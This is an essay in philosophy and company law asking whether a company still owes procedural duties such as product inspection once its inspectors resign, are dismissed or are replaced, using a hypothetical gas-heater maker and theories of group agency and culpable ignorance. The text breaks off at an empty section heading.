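# Whether organisations keep their procedural duties after the staff who carried them out are gone

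## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Organisations often have to take steps before they may reach a judgement or act on one. A drug company runs trials before it calls a drug safe, and a bank checks a customer's identity before it opens an account. The people who carry out these steps on the organisation's behalf may later leave or change jobs. Does the organisation still have to take the steps once those people have gone? The question belongs to both company law and the philosophy of group agency, which studies organisations as agents with their own beliefs and actions.

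Both obvious answers have problems. If the duty belonged to the staff, it left with them, and a company could escape an unwelcome safety check by getting rid of the people who ran it. If the duty belongs to the company, the company may have a duty that nobody in it can carry out, and many people think that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do.

### A heater company and five ways to lose its inspectors

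A hypothetical company makes portable gas heaters. A faulty heater can leak gas or fill a closed room with carbon monoxide, which has no smell, so a buyer cannot easily tell a good heater from a dangerous one. The company employs twelve inspectors. They take a sample of heaters from each batch, light them, look for leaks, measure the carbon monoxide in the exhaust and check that the gas shuts off when the flame goes out. The company declares the batch safe and sends it to the shops only after the inspectors have written up the results.

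Now suppose the company loses its inspectors. It could happen in at least five ways:

- Resignation: all twelve leave in the same week for better pay at a competitor. The managers did not want this and would gladly have them back.
- Dismissal: the managers sack all twelve to save money.
- Split: the managers break up the inspection unit and move its members to design, purchasing and customer complaints. All twelve still work in the building and still know how to test a heater, but testing batches is no longer anybody's job.
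- Software: a program takes over from the inspectors. It reads sensors on the production line and passes or fails each batch.
- Empty company: everyone leaves, directors included. What remains is an entry in a public register, a bank account and a warehouse of heaters that nobody has tested.

Whether a company's testing staff resign or the company dismisses them, the test room ends up empty. The two cases differ only in who decided that the staff would leave. That difference clearly affects how much anyone should blame the company, but it is much less clear that it affects what the company owes.

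Real organisations face versions of these cases. AI developers publish commitments to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but the teams that do the testing can shrink or break up. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, denied a report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. Constantin (2026) covers the dispute in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

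### Who can owe an inspection

The bearer of a duty is the person or organisation that owes it. An organisation is usually thought able to owe duties if it is a group agent, which means it has its own procedures for forming judgements and acting on them. Examples include companies, courts and government agencies.

In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins says that such a procedure has to turn members' beliefs and desires, along with the group's own earlier decisions, into new decisions. It also has to keep the group's decisions roughly coherent over time and across subjects. When the group decides to do something, the procedure usually also gives members roles that are together enough to get it done.

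The heater company fits this description. Suppose it has a rule that a batch fails if two heaters in the sample leak. Two heaters leak, but every manager privately suspects that the test rig was at fault and the batch is fine. Under the rule, the company still judges the batch unsafe and sends it back, though none of its managers holds that judgement. Collins has this kind of divergence in mind when she treats a group as an agent distinct from its members.

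That makes the company an agent, but not yet a moral agent, meaning an entity that can itself have moral duties and be open to blame for breaking them. Collins assumes this further step more than she defends it. She thinks that people who recognise moral reasons can design a procedure that mostly responds to them, and that occasional failures are no objection, since humans sometimes fail to respond too. A sceptic can reply that talk of what a company owes is just shorthand for what the people in it owe. The disagreement matters especially here because, if "the company must inspect" is shorthand for "the inspectors must inspect", then once the inspectors have gone the sentence must refer either to other people or to nobody.

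Collins's *Group duties* (2019) sorts collections of people by how organised they are. The people who happen to own one of the company's heaters are a mere "combination". If they share the aim of getting the heaters recalled but have no way of deciding things together, they are a "coalition". On this account, neither can bear a duty, and any duty that seems to belong to the crowd is really a set of separate duties, one for each person. If the owners set up an association with a committee and voting rules, they become a "collective", which can bear duties. The heater company is a collective in the resignation, dismissal, split and software cases, because its managers and directors can still run its procedures. In the empty company, the procedures are written down but nobody is there to run them, so it is an open question whether the registered company is still a group agent.

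To describe the bearer of a duty, we also need to distinguish a role from its occupant. A role is a position with its tasks and powers, and its occupant is the person who holds it at a given time. An inspector's role at the heater company includes the task of testing samples and the power to hold back a batch. After the resignations, the company has twelve vacant roles. After the split, every former occupant is still on the payroll, but the roles no longer exist. If the managers dismiss the inspectors, they may keep the roles open or remove them from the organisation chart as well. "The inspectors have gone" is in a sense true in all these cases, but it doesn't specify whether the roles are vacant or have been abolished.

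Roles matter because members' duties depend on them. On Collins's account, if a group has a duty to bring something about, each member has a duty to use his or her role, as appropriate, towards that end. She gives the example of a university with a duty to sell its investments in fossil fuels. A lecturer there should use her position to push for the sale, even if nothing in her contract mentions investments. A neighbour who does not work there might also have some reason to help, but not a member's duty, because the neighbour has no role to use. By the same reasoning, an inspector who left the heater company on Friday has no inspector's duty to test anything on Monday. Her former colleague in accounts, who has noticed batches going out untested, may well have a duty to raise it.

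### What the company owes

A procedural duty is a duty to take certain steps, such as inspecting, testing, checking or asking, before forming a judgement or acting on it. The idea owes much to the philosopher Gideon Rosen. In a passage that Harman quotes in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* (2011), Rosen describes such duties as always obligations to do things or to refrain from doing them: "to ask certain questions, to take careful notes, to stop and think". They are not obligations to know or believe anything in particular. Their purpose is for the agent to know what it needs to know when it has to act.

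A company can therefore do its procedural duty and still be wrong. If its inspectors test a proper sample with proper instruments, but the only cracked valve in the batch is in a heater they did not test, the company has taken the steps it owed and declared an unsafe batch safe. A company that skips the tests and correctly guesses that a batch is safe has failed in its duty, though nobody is harmed.

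A duty to inspect can be moral, epistemic or legal, or all three at once. Collins's working definition of a moral duty is a moral reason with high or presumptive force. Here the reason is that untested heaters can kill people. *Shared Epistemic Responsibility* follows the epistemologist Richard Feldman in defining an epistemic duty as one that an agent must fulfil to succeed as a believer, whether success means truth, justification or knowledge. A legal duty is one that a statute, regulation, contract or court order imposes and that a court or public authority can enforce. In a country with no rules on gas heaters, the company would have no statutory duty to test them but could still have a moral one. It could also lack good grounds for believing that its heaters were safe, even if the law allowed it to label them as safe.

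There are also two quite different things that "the company must inspect" might mean. A plain duty to inspect requires the inspection, and nothing else will do. A conditional duty has the form "inspect, or do not declare the product safe", and the company can meet it by inspecting or by withholding the declaration. For any one batch there are four possibilities:

| What the company does with the batch | Plain duty to inspect | Conditional duty |
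|---|---|---|
| Inspects, then declares it safe | met | met |
| Inspects, declares nothing | met | met |
| Does not inspect, declares nothing | broken | met |
| Does not inspect, declares it safe | broken | broken |

The two duties lead to different verdicts only in the third row, which is the one a company without inspectors should consider. A heater company that has lost all twelve inspectors and lets its batches pile up in the warehouse is breaking a plain duty every day but keeping a conditional one.

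The conditional duty should be worded to require that the company test a batch before declaring it safe. A test in March doesn't satisfy the duty for a declaration made in February. Sending a batch to the shops should also count as declaring it safe, because it treats the batch as safe. Otherwise the company could escape the duty by shipping heaters without a certificate. The company has other duties too. If it tests a batch, finds leaks and declares the batch safe anyway, it has met the duty to inspect first but has done something worse than failing to inspect.

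Most of a manufacturer's duties before it puts a product on sale seem conditional, since nobody is wronged by a heater that never leaves the warehouse. But some duties are plain, meaning that they have no such condition. For example, a company might have rented heaters to a chain of cafés and promised to inspect every one each November. The heaters are already in use, with customers sitting next to them, so the company no longer has a declaration to withhold, and staying silent would not fulfil its promise to inspect them.

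### Three things that can come apart

To discharge a duty is to do what it requires. A duty can persist while nobody discharges it, as an unpaid debt does. There are therefore three separate questions about the heater company after its inspectors have gone: whether the duty persists, whether the company can still do what the duty requires, and whether anyone is discharging it.

In ordinary talk, people easily confuse discharge, ability and persistence. "Nobody does the inspections any more" describes a lack of discharge. People move from that to "we can't do the inspections", which is about ability, and then to "we don't have to do them", which is about persistence. Each step needs an argument. The split case shows that the first step can fail, because nobody is testing batches, yet the managers could call twelve trained people back to the test room tomorrow morning. Most of the philosophical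 dispute is about the second step.

A duty can also lapse while the staff who carried it out remain. If the company stopped making heaters and switched to garden furniture, it would have no new batches of heaters to test, so its duty to test them would lapse even though the inspectors were still employed and able to work.

Ability also depends on the time allowed. The company cannot test a batch in the week after the resignations, but it probably can within three months, with some hiring and training. Someone who says that the company "cannot" inspect may mean this week or ever, and an argument that works for one meaning may not work for the other. In the software case, something is done to every batch, but it is unclear whether this counts as the inspection that the company owed. That is a question about discharge, and it would arise even if everyone agreed that the duty persisted.

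Collins discusses a case similar to the resignations, except that the roles were missing from the start. She supposes that Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, has a duty to operate in Syria but has no procedures for working there during the war, so no member has a role in which to do it. She suggests that the duty "transmutes" into a duty to create the roles, and that members then have a duty to use the positions they do hold to get this onto the agenda.

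"Transmutes" could mean that the old duty survives, with creating the roles as the first step in meeting it, or that a new duty to hire replaces it. The difference matters if November passes while the heater company is hiring as fast as it can. The company has then failed the cafés, perhaps with an excuse, if the old duty survives, but has not failed them at all if that duty has been replaced. Collins says that we would not want to deny that the charity has the duty to operate in Syria, which favours the first reading. On either reading, her solution relies on remaining members who can put hiring on the agenda. The heater company has such people in every case except the last, in which the directors have gone too.

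## Why a company must inspect before it judges a product safe

Discussions of the duty to check before believing usually start with the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he imagines a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, and the owner suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of the worry by reasoning that the ship has survived plenty of storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

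Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he reached that belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely, and says the owner is just as guilty, because his guilt depends on how he formed the belief. The same applies to a heater company that skips its tests and happens to ship a sound batch.

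### When ignorance excuses

The shipowner had doubts and suppressed them, which is close to what lawyers call wilful blindness. A company that has lost its inspectors may have no doubts to suppress, because none of its remaining staff think to ask whether its product is safe. Gideon Rosen's work on ignorance also covers this kind of case. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *How We Fail to Know*, summarises his view that ignorance is blameworthy, or "culpable", only if the agent has already failed in some duty to find things out. Rosen calls these duties "procedural obligations", and they are the procedural duties described in the previous section.

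The philosopher Holly Smith calls the failure to inform oneself the "benighting act" and the harmful act later done in ignorance the "unwitting act". De Haan (2021), in *Collective culpable ignorance*, gives the example of a patient who dies because the doctor did not know about an allergy. If the doctor misread the chart, she is to blame for the misreading and therefore for the death. If a junior colleague never recorded the allergy, the doctor has an excuse for not knowing about it and therefore for the treatment. At the heater company, the benighting act is leaving a batch untested and the unwitting act is sending a leaking heater to a shop.

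Rosen draws a much stricter conclusion from this. Suppose a manager skipped the test because he didn't know that one was due. His ignorance is culpable only if he had earlier failed to find out what his job involved, and he may have been ignorant then too. Rosen thinks this regress ends in blame only if somebody at some point knew what they ought to do and did something else, which philosophers call akrasia. De Haan contrasts him with William FitzPatrick, who thinks ordinary vices such as laziness, overconfidence and incuriosity are enough for blame, even if the person never noticed that he was doing wrong.

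This disagreement matters little if the heater company's managers sack twelve inspectors knowing that its rules require a test, because they are culpable on either view. It matters more if the inspectors resigned and a new production manager never learned that batches needed testing. Rosen then has to find someone earlier who knowingly botched the handover, and there may be nobody, while FitzPatrick can blame the new manager for not asking. Both positions concern blame for breaking a procedural duty, so neither gives the company a reason to think that it has no such duty.

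### How much checking is enough

Nobody can check everything, so there must be a standard for when an agent has checked enough. The philosopher Nathan Biebel compares two cases. Steve, a doctor who is late for golf, glances at a patient's chart, misses the penicillin allergy and prescribes penicillin, which nearly kills the patient. In the other case, Clive tells his guest Zaria that the tea is in the cupboard, and she makes herself a cup of black tea, not knowing that he was saving it for his mother's birthday. Reading the chart properly would have taken Steve about as little effort as asking Clive would have taken Zaria. Yet only Steve is to blame, so the difference can't be how easy it was to find out.

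Biebel thinks three things decide whether an agent should have known better: the evidence it holds, whether it has carried out its procedural duties, and the stakes. Judged on the evidence alone, Steve would not be at fault, because he never saw the entry about the allergy and his belief fits everything he did see. He is at fault because he had a duty to the patient to check the chart properly. A mistake about penicillin can kill, which is why Steve had this duty even though Zaria had no duty to ask Clive a question.

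The stakes here depend on both how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be. A parent whose child has a known peanut allergy must read food labels. Other parents may hand out peanut butter, even though any child might have developed an allergy since last week, because the chance is tiny and they have no practical way to find out. If a duty to check took no account of probability, there would always be something more to check.

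Biebel (2023), in *Pragmatic encroachment and justified group belief*, argues that stakes also affect whether a belief is justified. In one example, Sarah is going to lunch on her day off, and a stranger on the platform tells her that the next train is the express. Nathan hears the same thing from a similar stranger, but he is on his way to hand in the forms for a work permit. If he takes the slow train, he will miss the appointment, lose his work contract and have to leave the country. Both are 80% confident that the next train is the express. Biebel says that Sarah is justified in believing this and Nathan is not, at least until he has checked. The view that practical risks can raise the standard for justification in this way is called pragmatic encroachment.

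### The arithmetic of one batch

How much checking a product needs depends on the harm it could do. Suppose that 2% of the heater company's batches contain a faulty valve, and that a faulty batch does $5 million of harm if it reaches the shops. An inspection costs $20,000, catches 90% of faulty batches and never fails a good one. The expected harm from shipping an untested batch is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. Inspection avoids 90% of that, or $90,000, which is more than the $20,000 it costs.

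A batch that passes inspection may still be faulty, because the inspectors miss one faulty batch in ten. Out of 1,000 batches, 20 are faulty and the inspectors catch 18 of them. Of the 982 batches that pass, 2 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 2% to about 0.2%.

| | Before inspection | After one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a faulty valve | 2% | about 0.2% |
| Expected harm if the batch ships | $100,000 | about $10,200 |
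| Expected harm that an inspection (or a second one) avoids | $90,000 | about $9,200 |
| Cost of that inspection | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The first inspection is easily worth its cost, but a second is not, even on the generous assumption that it would catch 90% of what the first missed. An inspection is worth paying for only if the probability of a fault is above about 0.44%, so the company should keep checking until it is at least 99.56% confident that the batch is safe. It is 98% confident before inspection, which is too low, and about 99.8% confident after a pass, when it can stop. If a faulty batch did only $1 million of harm, inspection would cost $20,000 to avoid an expected $18,000 of harm, and on these figures the company could ship without inspecting.

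The calculation is crude because it leaves out the cost of scrapping a failed batch and treats a dollar of harm to a customer as no worse than a dollar of expense to the company, which most people would think too kind to the company. But only the $20,000 figure depends on having inspectors on the payroll. If all twelve leave and the company has to pay an outside laboratory three times as much, inspection still avoids more harm than it costs, as it would at any price up to $90,000 a batch. Above that price, or if nobody will do the work at any price, the company can still prevent harm by keeping the batch in the warehouse.

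### When the agent is a company

Biebel's thesis is that ignorance excuses an agent only if it is justified, and that an agent is culpable despite its ignorance only if the ignorance is unjustified. He later extended the thesis to group agents, such as companies. If every company that does wrong out of ignorance is either excused or culpable, then justified ignorance always excuses a company and unjustified ignorance never does.

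Biebel denies that a company's procedural duties are just the duties of its members, even though a company can only check things through its members. His example is very close to the heater company. He imagines a maker of medical equipment whose board has dismissed the whole safety inspection department after lawsuits over its poor work. The company now has nobody to inspect its products, but he says it does not follow that it may judge them safe without inspecting them. The inspectors could have resigned at any time without breaking a duty.

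Biebel is only denying that one thing follows from another. He does not go on to prove that the duty survives, but his three factors give him more of an argument than he makes. When the inspectors leave, the heaters are as dangerous as they were the day before, and the company knows no more about the next batch. So the amount of checking that would justify a judgement of safety has not changed. The peanut example does suggest that an agent may be excused if there is no way of finding out. But parents have to feed their children something, and any food might in principle have become dangerous, whereas a company doesn't have to declare a batch safe.

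Biebel also thinks that the duty does not pass to whoever is able to carry it out. In one example, Kate, a retired inspector, is jogging past a factory when its last inspector storms out, and she overhears that nobody is left to do the tests. Her training does not give her the duty to do them. Biebel even thinks the company should refuse her help until she has proved her training and formally joined, so that she is accountable for the work.

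A company has some procedural duties that a person acting alone does not. For example, Yuri tests brake pads and finds that a new line cracks in cold weather. He reports this through the company's messaging system, which crashes several times and sends the managers an error alert each time. They get so many of these alerts that they ignore them all, including the one containing Yuri's warning, and they release the brake pads. Yuri did his tests properly, but the company is culpably ignorant because it knew that its messages were not getting through and did nothing about it. A company with excellent inspectors can therefore fail in its procedural duties if their results never reach the people who sign off the batches.

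The managers in that story are culpably ignorant along with the company. More surprisingly, Biebel claims that a company can be culpably ignorant when none of its members is. He imagines a company called Acme that has developed an artificial hip. Tests by its own scientists provide strong evidence that the hip is safe. Company policy also requires tests by independent laboratories, but those take time, and Calvin, who runs the project, stands to lose a large bonus if he waits. The board trusts him after 25 years of good results and lets him decide. He sells the hips without waiting for the independent results, which then show a high risk of severe infection.

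Biebel argues that Calvin was justified in privately believing the hip was safe, because outside his job he could do no harm by acting on that belief. Acme's belief was not justified, because the company was about to supply hospitals. So Acme is culpably ignorant that the hip is dangerous, though nobody who works there is. Calvin still did wrong by knowingly ignoring the policy, and the board did wrong by knowingly letting him, which is why Biebel gives the board most of the blame. Biebel can therefore agree with Stephanie Collins that whenever a group breaks a duty, some member has broken one too, and he doesn't need the more contentious claim that a company can be blameworthy when nobody in it has done anything wrong.

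The argument is weakest on Calvin's private belief. He doesn't need an opinion about artificial hips outside his job, so judging that opinion by the low stakes of his private life is odd. A critic could say that his belief was unjustified too. Acme would then have a culpably ignorant member, but Acme's own failure would be just as bad.

De Haan reaches a similar result without assuming that the group is an agent. In his example, two scientists, John and Eve, belong to a think-tank that watches for epidemics. John has proved that a virus becomes deadly in certain conditions, and Eve that those conditions are arising in a particular region. Each keeps quiet for fear that somebody will steal the result. Neither could have predicted the outbreak alone, so each has an excuse for not foreseeing it. Together they could have predicted it easily, so de Haan concludes that they are jointly culpable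 for their ignorance, though neither is culpable individually. Even if companies are not moral agents, then, the staff who remain at the heater company may jointly have no excuse for not knowing about a fault, though each of them has one individually.

If groups can be blamed, they should also be able to plead ignorance. *Group excuse from blameless ignorance* (Brown 2022) starts from this idea and gives the example of a government that defends its handling of the coronavirus pandemic by saying it didn't know how infectious a new variant was. Brown's later book, *Groups as Epistemic and Moral Agents*, offers a non-summative account of such excuses, in which a group's excuse is not simply the sum of its members' excuses. If that is right, the heater company cannot excuse itself just by showing that everyone still on the payroll is blameless. The accountant, the van driver and the designer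 may all have had good reason to assume that someone was testing the batches, while the company had none.

### When a company's belief is justified

Biebel's thesis makes the company's excuse depend on whether its belief was justified, so it needs some account of what justifies the belief of a group. The most discussed account is Jennifer Lackey's, from 2016. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, quotes it in full before attacking it. Lackey thinks that a group justifiedly believes something when, and only when, it meets two conditions:

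- A significant percentage of the operative members (those whose beliefs settle what the group believes) justifiedly believe it, and their reasons are coherent when put together.
- If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and deliberated about it rationally, as their individual and group epistemic requirements demand, no further evidence would emerge that left the belief insufficiently probable.

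Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, quotes Lackey as allowing that the "significant percentage" may be a single dictatorial member. If a domineering founder runs a heater company, his belief about a batch could be the only one that counts.

The disclosure condition refers to requirements, and this brings in the duty to investigate. Silva adapts one of Lackey's cases to show why an account needs this duty. Three detectives spend ten minutes looking into the possible theft of a painting. Everything they find suggests that it was stolen, so all three believe it was. They know they could easily find out more, and five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. Their belief fits all the evidence they have, but the team isn't justified in holding it, because they should have had more.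 Evidence that a group ought to have gathered can count against its belief even though nobody in the group has seen it. A company makes the same mistake when it relies on its suppliers' good reputation to ship a batch that it could easily have tested.

Silva agrees with Lackey about the detectives but thinks her account fails elsewhere. He imagines a jury whose members all privately believe the defendant is guilty because they used tea leaves to decide how to weigh the evidence. They know that tea leaves have no place in a courtroom, so they deliberate using only proper reasoning from the evidence, and convict on that basis. The jury's belief seems justified although no juror's is, and Lackey's account does not allow for that.

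He also describes a board that reaches a sound conclusion from complicated evidence. Some days later, every director privately loses confidence in the conclusion because the charts are too hard to remember. But each assumes that the others still believe it, and they all keep acting on it. Silva says the board still believes the conclusion and is justified in doing so. Biebel finds the case hard to imagine, since people can reasonably stay confident in a conclusion after forgetting the details.

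Koscholke has a neater case against the same part of Lackey's account. The founder of a lemonade company protects her recipe with a password that has as many characters as she has employees. She tells one employee the first character, and tells each of the others only what their character must be if the previous one is a certain character. None of them has any belief about what the last character is, but together they can work out the whole password. Koscholke thinks the group knows the password. Lackey would probably reply that the group is only in a position to know it, as someone with an unopened letter is in a position to know its contents.

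The heater company could face the same question after the split, when its former inspectors work in different departments. Suppose that purchasing has a supplier's warning about some valves and design has the list of batches that used them. It is debatable whether the company knows which batches are dangerous, but Lackey's disclosure condition makes that less important. Under this condition, the company's belief that those batches are safe is already unjustified, because it could not be maintained if the two departments shared this information.

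Silva's last complaint is about the same condition. He asks how long the imagined deliberation is supposed to last, since some evidence would emerge only after months. He also thinks the condition is too strict, because the members could lose their justification over a brilliant and unlikely line of reasoning that they might have thought of but didn't.

In his own account, a group's belief based on certain evidence is justified if the evidence is good enough, enough of the operative members hold nothing that undermines it, and the group believes responsibly. A group believes responsibly when it bases its belief on the evidence properly and enough of its operative members have carried out the epistemic duties of their roles.

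The two accounts seem to disagree about a lucky company. Suppose the heater company doesn't test a batch that is in fact sound. A test would have found nothing bad, so Lackey's disclosure condition appears to give no grounds for complaint. Silva says outright that this kind of luck does not make a group responsible, and Clifford would agree about the ship that came home. Silva is right, because the duty to inspect would be useless as a guide if companies found out only afterwards whether they had needed to inspect.

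Silva's account does worse when the inspectors have gone. Its test of responsibility is whether enough operative members have carried out the duties attached to their roles. Once the managers have sacked the inspectors and abolished their posts, no one has an inspector's duties, so no one is neglecting them. If everyone who is left does their own job well, the company may pass the test. The account would then wrongly make it easier for a company to believe responsibly that its heaters are safe after it has got rid of the people who checked them.

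Silva could answer that 98% is not good enough evidence when a faulty batch does $5 million of harm, but his account would then have to let the stakes affect how much evidence is enough. He could also say that a manager's role includes not signing off untested batches. That is plausible for most managers, but it depends on how the company defines its roles, which it is free to change. It seems safer to say, as Biebel does, that some procedural duties belong to the company and stay with it when the organisation chart changes. Lackey's account allows for such duties, because it mentions group requirements as well as individual ones.

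### Does the duty have anything to do with belief?

A critic could accept that the company has a moral duty to inspect, and perhaps a legal one, but deny that breaking it makes the company's belief any less justified. On this view, justification depends only on evidence. The philosophers Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who reject the view, call it purism and define it as the claim that two people with equally strong evidence are equally well placed to know. A purist would say that Sarah and Nathan are equally justified in believing that the train is the express, and that Nathan merely has more reason to make sure. Rosen also opposes tying blame to justification. He thinks a person can be justified and still blameworthy, or unjustified and still excused.

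Lackey takes a similar view of stakes, although her own account includes group requirements. Simion (2022), in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups', Jennifer Lackey*, reports that Lackey dismisses cases in which a group and its members have different amounts to lose, arguing that such cases confuse practical with epistemic justification. Simion thinks Lackey is right to dismiss them.

This is a serious problem for Biebel's treatment of Acme, which relies entirely on a difference in stakes. It is less of a problem for the detective case, because the detectives' belief about the painting still looks unjustified after ten minutes' work, even though nothing terrible happens if they are wrong. A purist can explain this by pointing out that the detectives know they have barely looked and that more evidence is within easy reach, which gives them a reason to doubt their conclusion. A heater company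 that knows it has tested nothing has the same reason for doubt.

Simion's discussion of juries suggests another reply. In one case, a judge excludes some reliable hearsay, and without it the jury concludes that the defendant is innocent, though every juror privately suspects otherwise. Lackey says that the jury is justified only in a legal sense. Simion answers that a jury's purpose is to weigh evidence, so the rules about which evidence it may use are epistemic and help to make it a jury. The same could be said of a testing laboratory and its rule against certifying anything untested, and perhaps of a heater company's inspection unit. It is harder to say of the company itself, which exists mainly to make and sell heaters.

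Clifford anticipated the objection. He admits that the shipowner might be certain his ship is sound and still recognise a duty to have her examined before trusting people's lives to her. He then argues that belief and action cannot be separated so neatly, because someone who has already made up his mind will not investigate fairly. But the admission is enough to support the heater company's duty to inspect a batch or not declare it safe, because declaring a batch safe is an action. If the purists are right, a manager who declares an untested batch safe at 98% confidence may have a reasonable belief, but he still exposes customers to $100,000 of expected harm when spending $20,000 would remove most of it.

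## Corporate personhood and whose duty it is

Whatever skipping a test does to the company's beliefs, somebody has to owe the duty not to declare an untested batch safe. Biebel says that the company owes it. The argument that the company goes on owing it after the inspectors leave has four premises:

1. The company, and not its inspectors, is the bearer of the duty to test a batch before declaring it safe.
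2. The company still exists after the inspectors leave.
3. A duty lasts as long as its bearer and its grounds (the facts that give rise to it) both last.
4. The grounds of this duty still hold, because faulty heaters can kill and the company is still selling heaters.

If all four premises are true, the company still has a duty to carry out the inspection when no staff are left in the test room. Most critics dispute the first premise because they think only human beings can have moral duties.

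### Legal persons and moral agents

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, owe duties and sue in its own name. The heater company became a legal person when an official entered it in the public register. If a statute says that the manufacturer must test gas heaters, the manufacturer is the company, not any of the twelve inspectors. So the legal version of the first premise is easy to defend.

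An organisation's legal personhood doesn't establish that it has moral duties, so that claim needs a separate argument. Some countries have made rivers legal persons, yet nobody blames a river for flooding. An unregistered village gardening club may not be a legal person, but if its committee votes to look after the churchyard and then forgets, the village can reasonably complain that the club broke its promise. Diamantis (2018), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, observes that lawyers tend to regard corporate personhood as a useful fiction, whereas many philosophers think that complex corporations really have a moral personality.

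### The case for companies as moral agents

Peter French gave the best-known argument in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He took a test of agency from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that someone is the agent of an event if what they did can be truly described as something they did intentionally. French argued that companies pass this test because they have what he called a corporate internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of who reports to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own, including the policies that those decisions should serve.

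The production manager at the heater company has authority under the chart to release a batch, but under the rules her signature counts only if the inspectors' written results are attached. When she signs under those rules, the company releases the batch. Its reason is its policy of supplying shops with tested heaters, even if she signs because she wants to go home. If she writes a release on a napkin as a favour to a shopkeeper, the company has not released the batch.

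French's critics replied that people in real companies often ignore the chart. If the production manager has been signing without results for years and everyone accepts her signature, the rule on paper no longer describes how the company decides. French could say that the real structure is the practice, not the document. That seems right, but it means a company can change what counts as its decision just by getting into bad habits.

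Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), rely on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors have to decide whether a batch is safe, and agree that it is safe only if the valves are sound, the burners are clean and the cut-offs work. They vote as follows:

| | Valves sound? | Burners clean? | Cut-offs work? | Batch safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
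| Chloe | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the company adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself by holding that all three parts are fine and that the batch is unsafe. It could instead vote only on the parts and draw the conclusion from them, but then it would judge the batch safe although every director thinks otherwise. (A sensible heater company would reject the batch if even one director found a fault, but that rule also departs from majority opinion.) List and Pettit infer that a group can't stay consistent over many connected decisions by copying what most of its members think about each one. It has to let its earlier judgements constrain its later ones, which is why they regard it as an agent distinct from its members.

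List and Pettit then set three conditions for holding any agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence it needs to judge the options, and control which option it takes. A company without inspectors can still meet the second condition, even though it has no evidence about its heaters. It is choosing whether to declare an untested batch safe, and to judge that, it only needs to know that nobody has tested the batch.

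Collins gives the example of a team of lifeguards that can carry out a complicated rescue only because it has worked out in advance who does what. The team can't make Sandra drag the boat to the water, but it has arranged for Sandy to do it if Sandra doesn't. Collins calls this structural control, and thinks it is enough control for the team to have a duty of its own. The heater company had structural control over testing as long as a colleague would cover for any inspector who was ill. It had much less when it lost all twelve inspectors at once, unless its managers could quickly hire replacements.

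### What the sceptics must say instead

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has argued since the 1980s that companies are not morally responsible for anything. He holds that the agent responsible for an act is the one that forms the intention and carries it out by moving its own body. A company has only the bodies of the people who work for it, and those people decide for themselves whether to move. David Rönnegard, another sceptic, says that a moral agent must be able to form intentions and choose freely whether to act on them. He regards talk of a company's intentions as a loose description of what people have decided.

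Velasquez's condition is consistent with holding a gangster responsible for a murder he orders, even if someone else pulls the trigger, because the gangster gave the order himself. A company can give an order only through people. Collins compares a group to a runner, whose legs and lungs can each do their part in a ten-kilometre run but need the runner to coordinate them. A sceptic can answer that employees, unlike legs, can quit. Neither side seems able to persuade the other, because they disagree about whether reliably coordinating other people's choices can amount to a choice.

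Some sceptics also think belief in corporate moral agency does practical harm. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* blames that belief for the weakness of corporate social responsibility, and suggests pursuing such responsibility as a political goal instead. On this view, people worried about untested heaters should campaign for a law on testing rather than appeal to the company's conscience.

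The sceptic can still hold that someone owes the inspection by replacing the first premise with a claim about people, namely that each director and manager has a duty to see that no untested batch goes out as safe. This works well for the conditional duty, since no single bearer has to remain through a change of staff. Suppose the whole board and every manager leave on Friday and a new team arrives on Monday. The new team has the duty as soon as it can send out a batch, because the heaters are just as dangerous under its management.

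The plain duty to inspect the cafés' heaters in November is harder for the sceptic to explain. Suppose that the directors who made the promise have all retired, and that the new directors, who could send someone to the cafés, never promised anything. If only individuals owe moral duties, the cafés seem to have a claim only against the retired directors, who can no longer send anyone.

The sceptic's best answer is that anyone who becomes a director agrees to honour the company's existing contracts. The company has a legal duty throughout, and each new director takes on a moral duty to see that the company meets it. That covers the cafés, but not a promise that no court would enforce, such as an informal offer to test a village hall's heater for free. The new directors might decide to keep that promise, but the sceptic has trouble explaining why they ought to. Someone who thinks that companies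 owe moral duties can say they ought to because the company promised.

There may also be a gap in blame. Pettit thinks that holding only individuals responsible may leave "a deficit in the accounting books", because each person may have been blamelessly ignorant, under pressure or reasonably convinced that they could make no difference. French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane went further and claimed that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot, even in principle, pass to the individuals involved. Garrett (1989) calls this the thesis of unredistributable corporate moral responsibility and thinks its defenders have not proved it.

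Simion, Kelp and Pettigrove (2024), in *Group Evidence, Group Belief, and Group Responsibility Transmission*, give an example that seems to support French and Werhane. Four scientists in a group called ScienceLab develop a medicine, and each does their job impeccably. The lab's safety checks have a structural flaw that none of the four knows about or is to blame for, so nobody discovers the medicine's horrible side effects. Simion, Kelp and Pettigrove say that ScienceLab is accountable for the harm and that none of the scientists is.

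Collins would ask who set up the checks. If that person could have designed better ones, they failed in a duty, perhaps with a good excuse. If nobody could have, she would deny that the lab had a duty to have better ones. She allows that a member can fail without being to blame, so she could accept that all four scientists are blameless and still insist that someone, perhaps one of them, fell short. A company that has lost its inspectors is rarely in ScienceLab's position, because somebody there usually knows that they are gone.

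### Staying the same company

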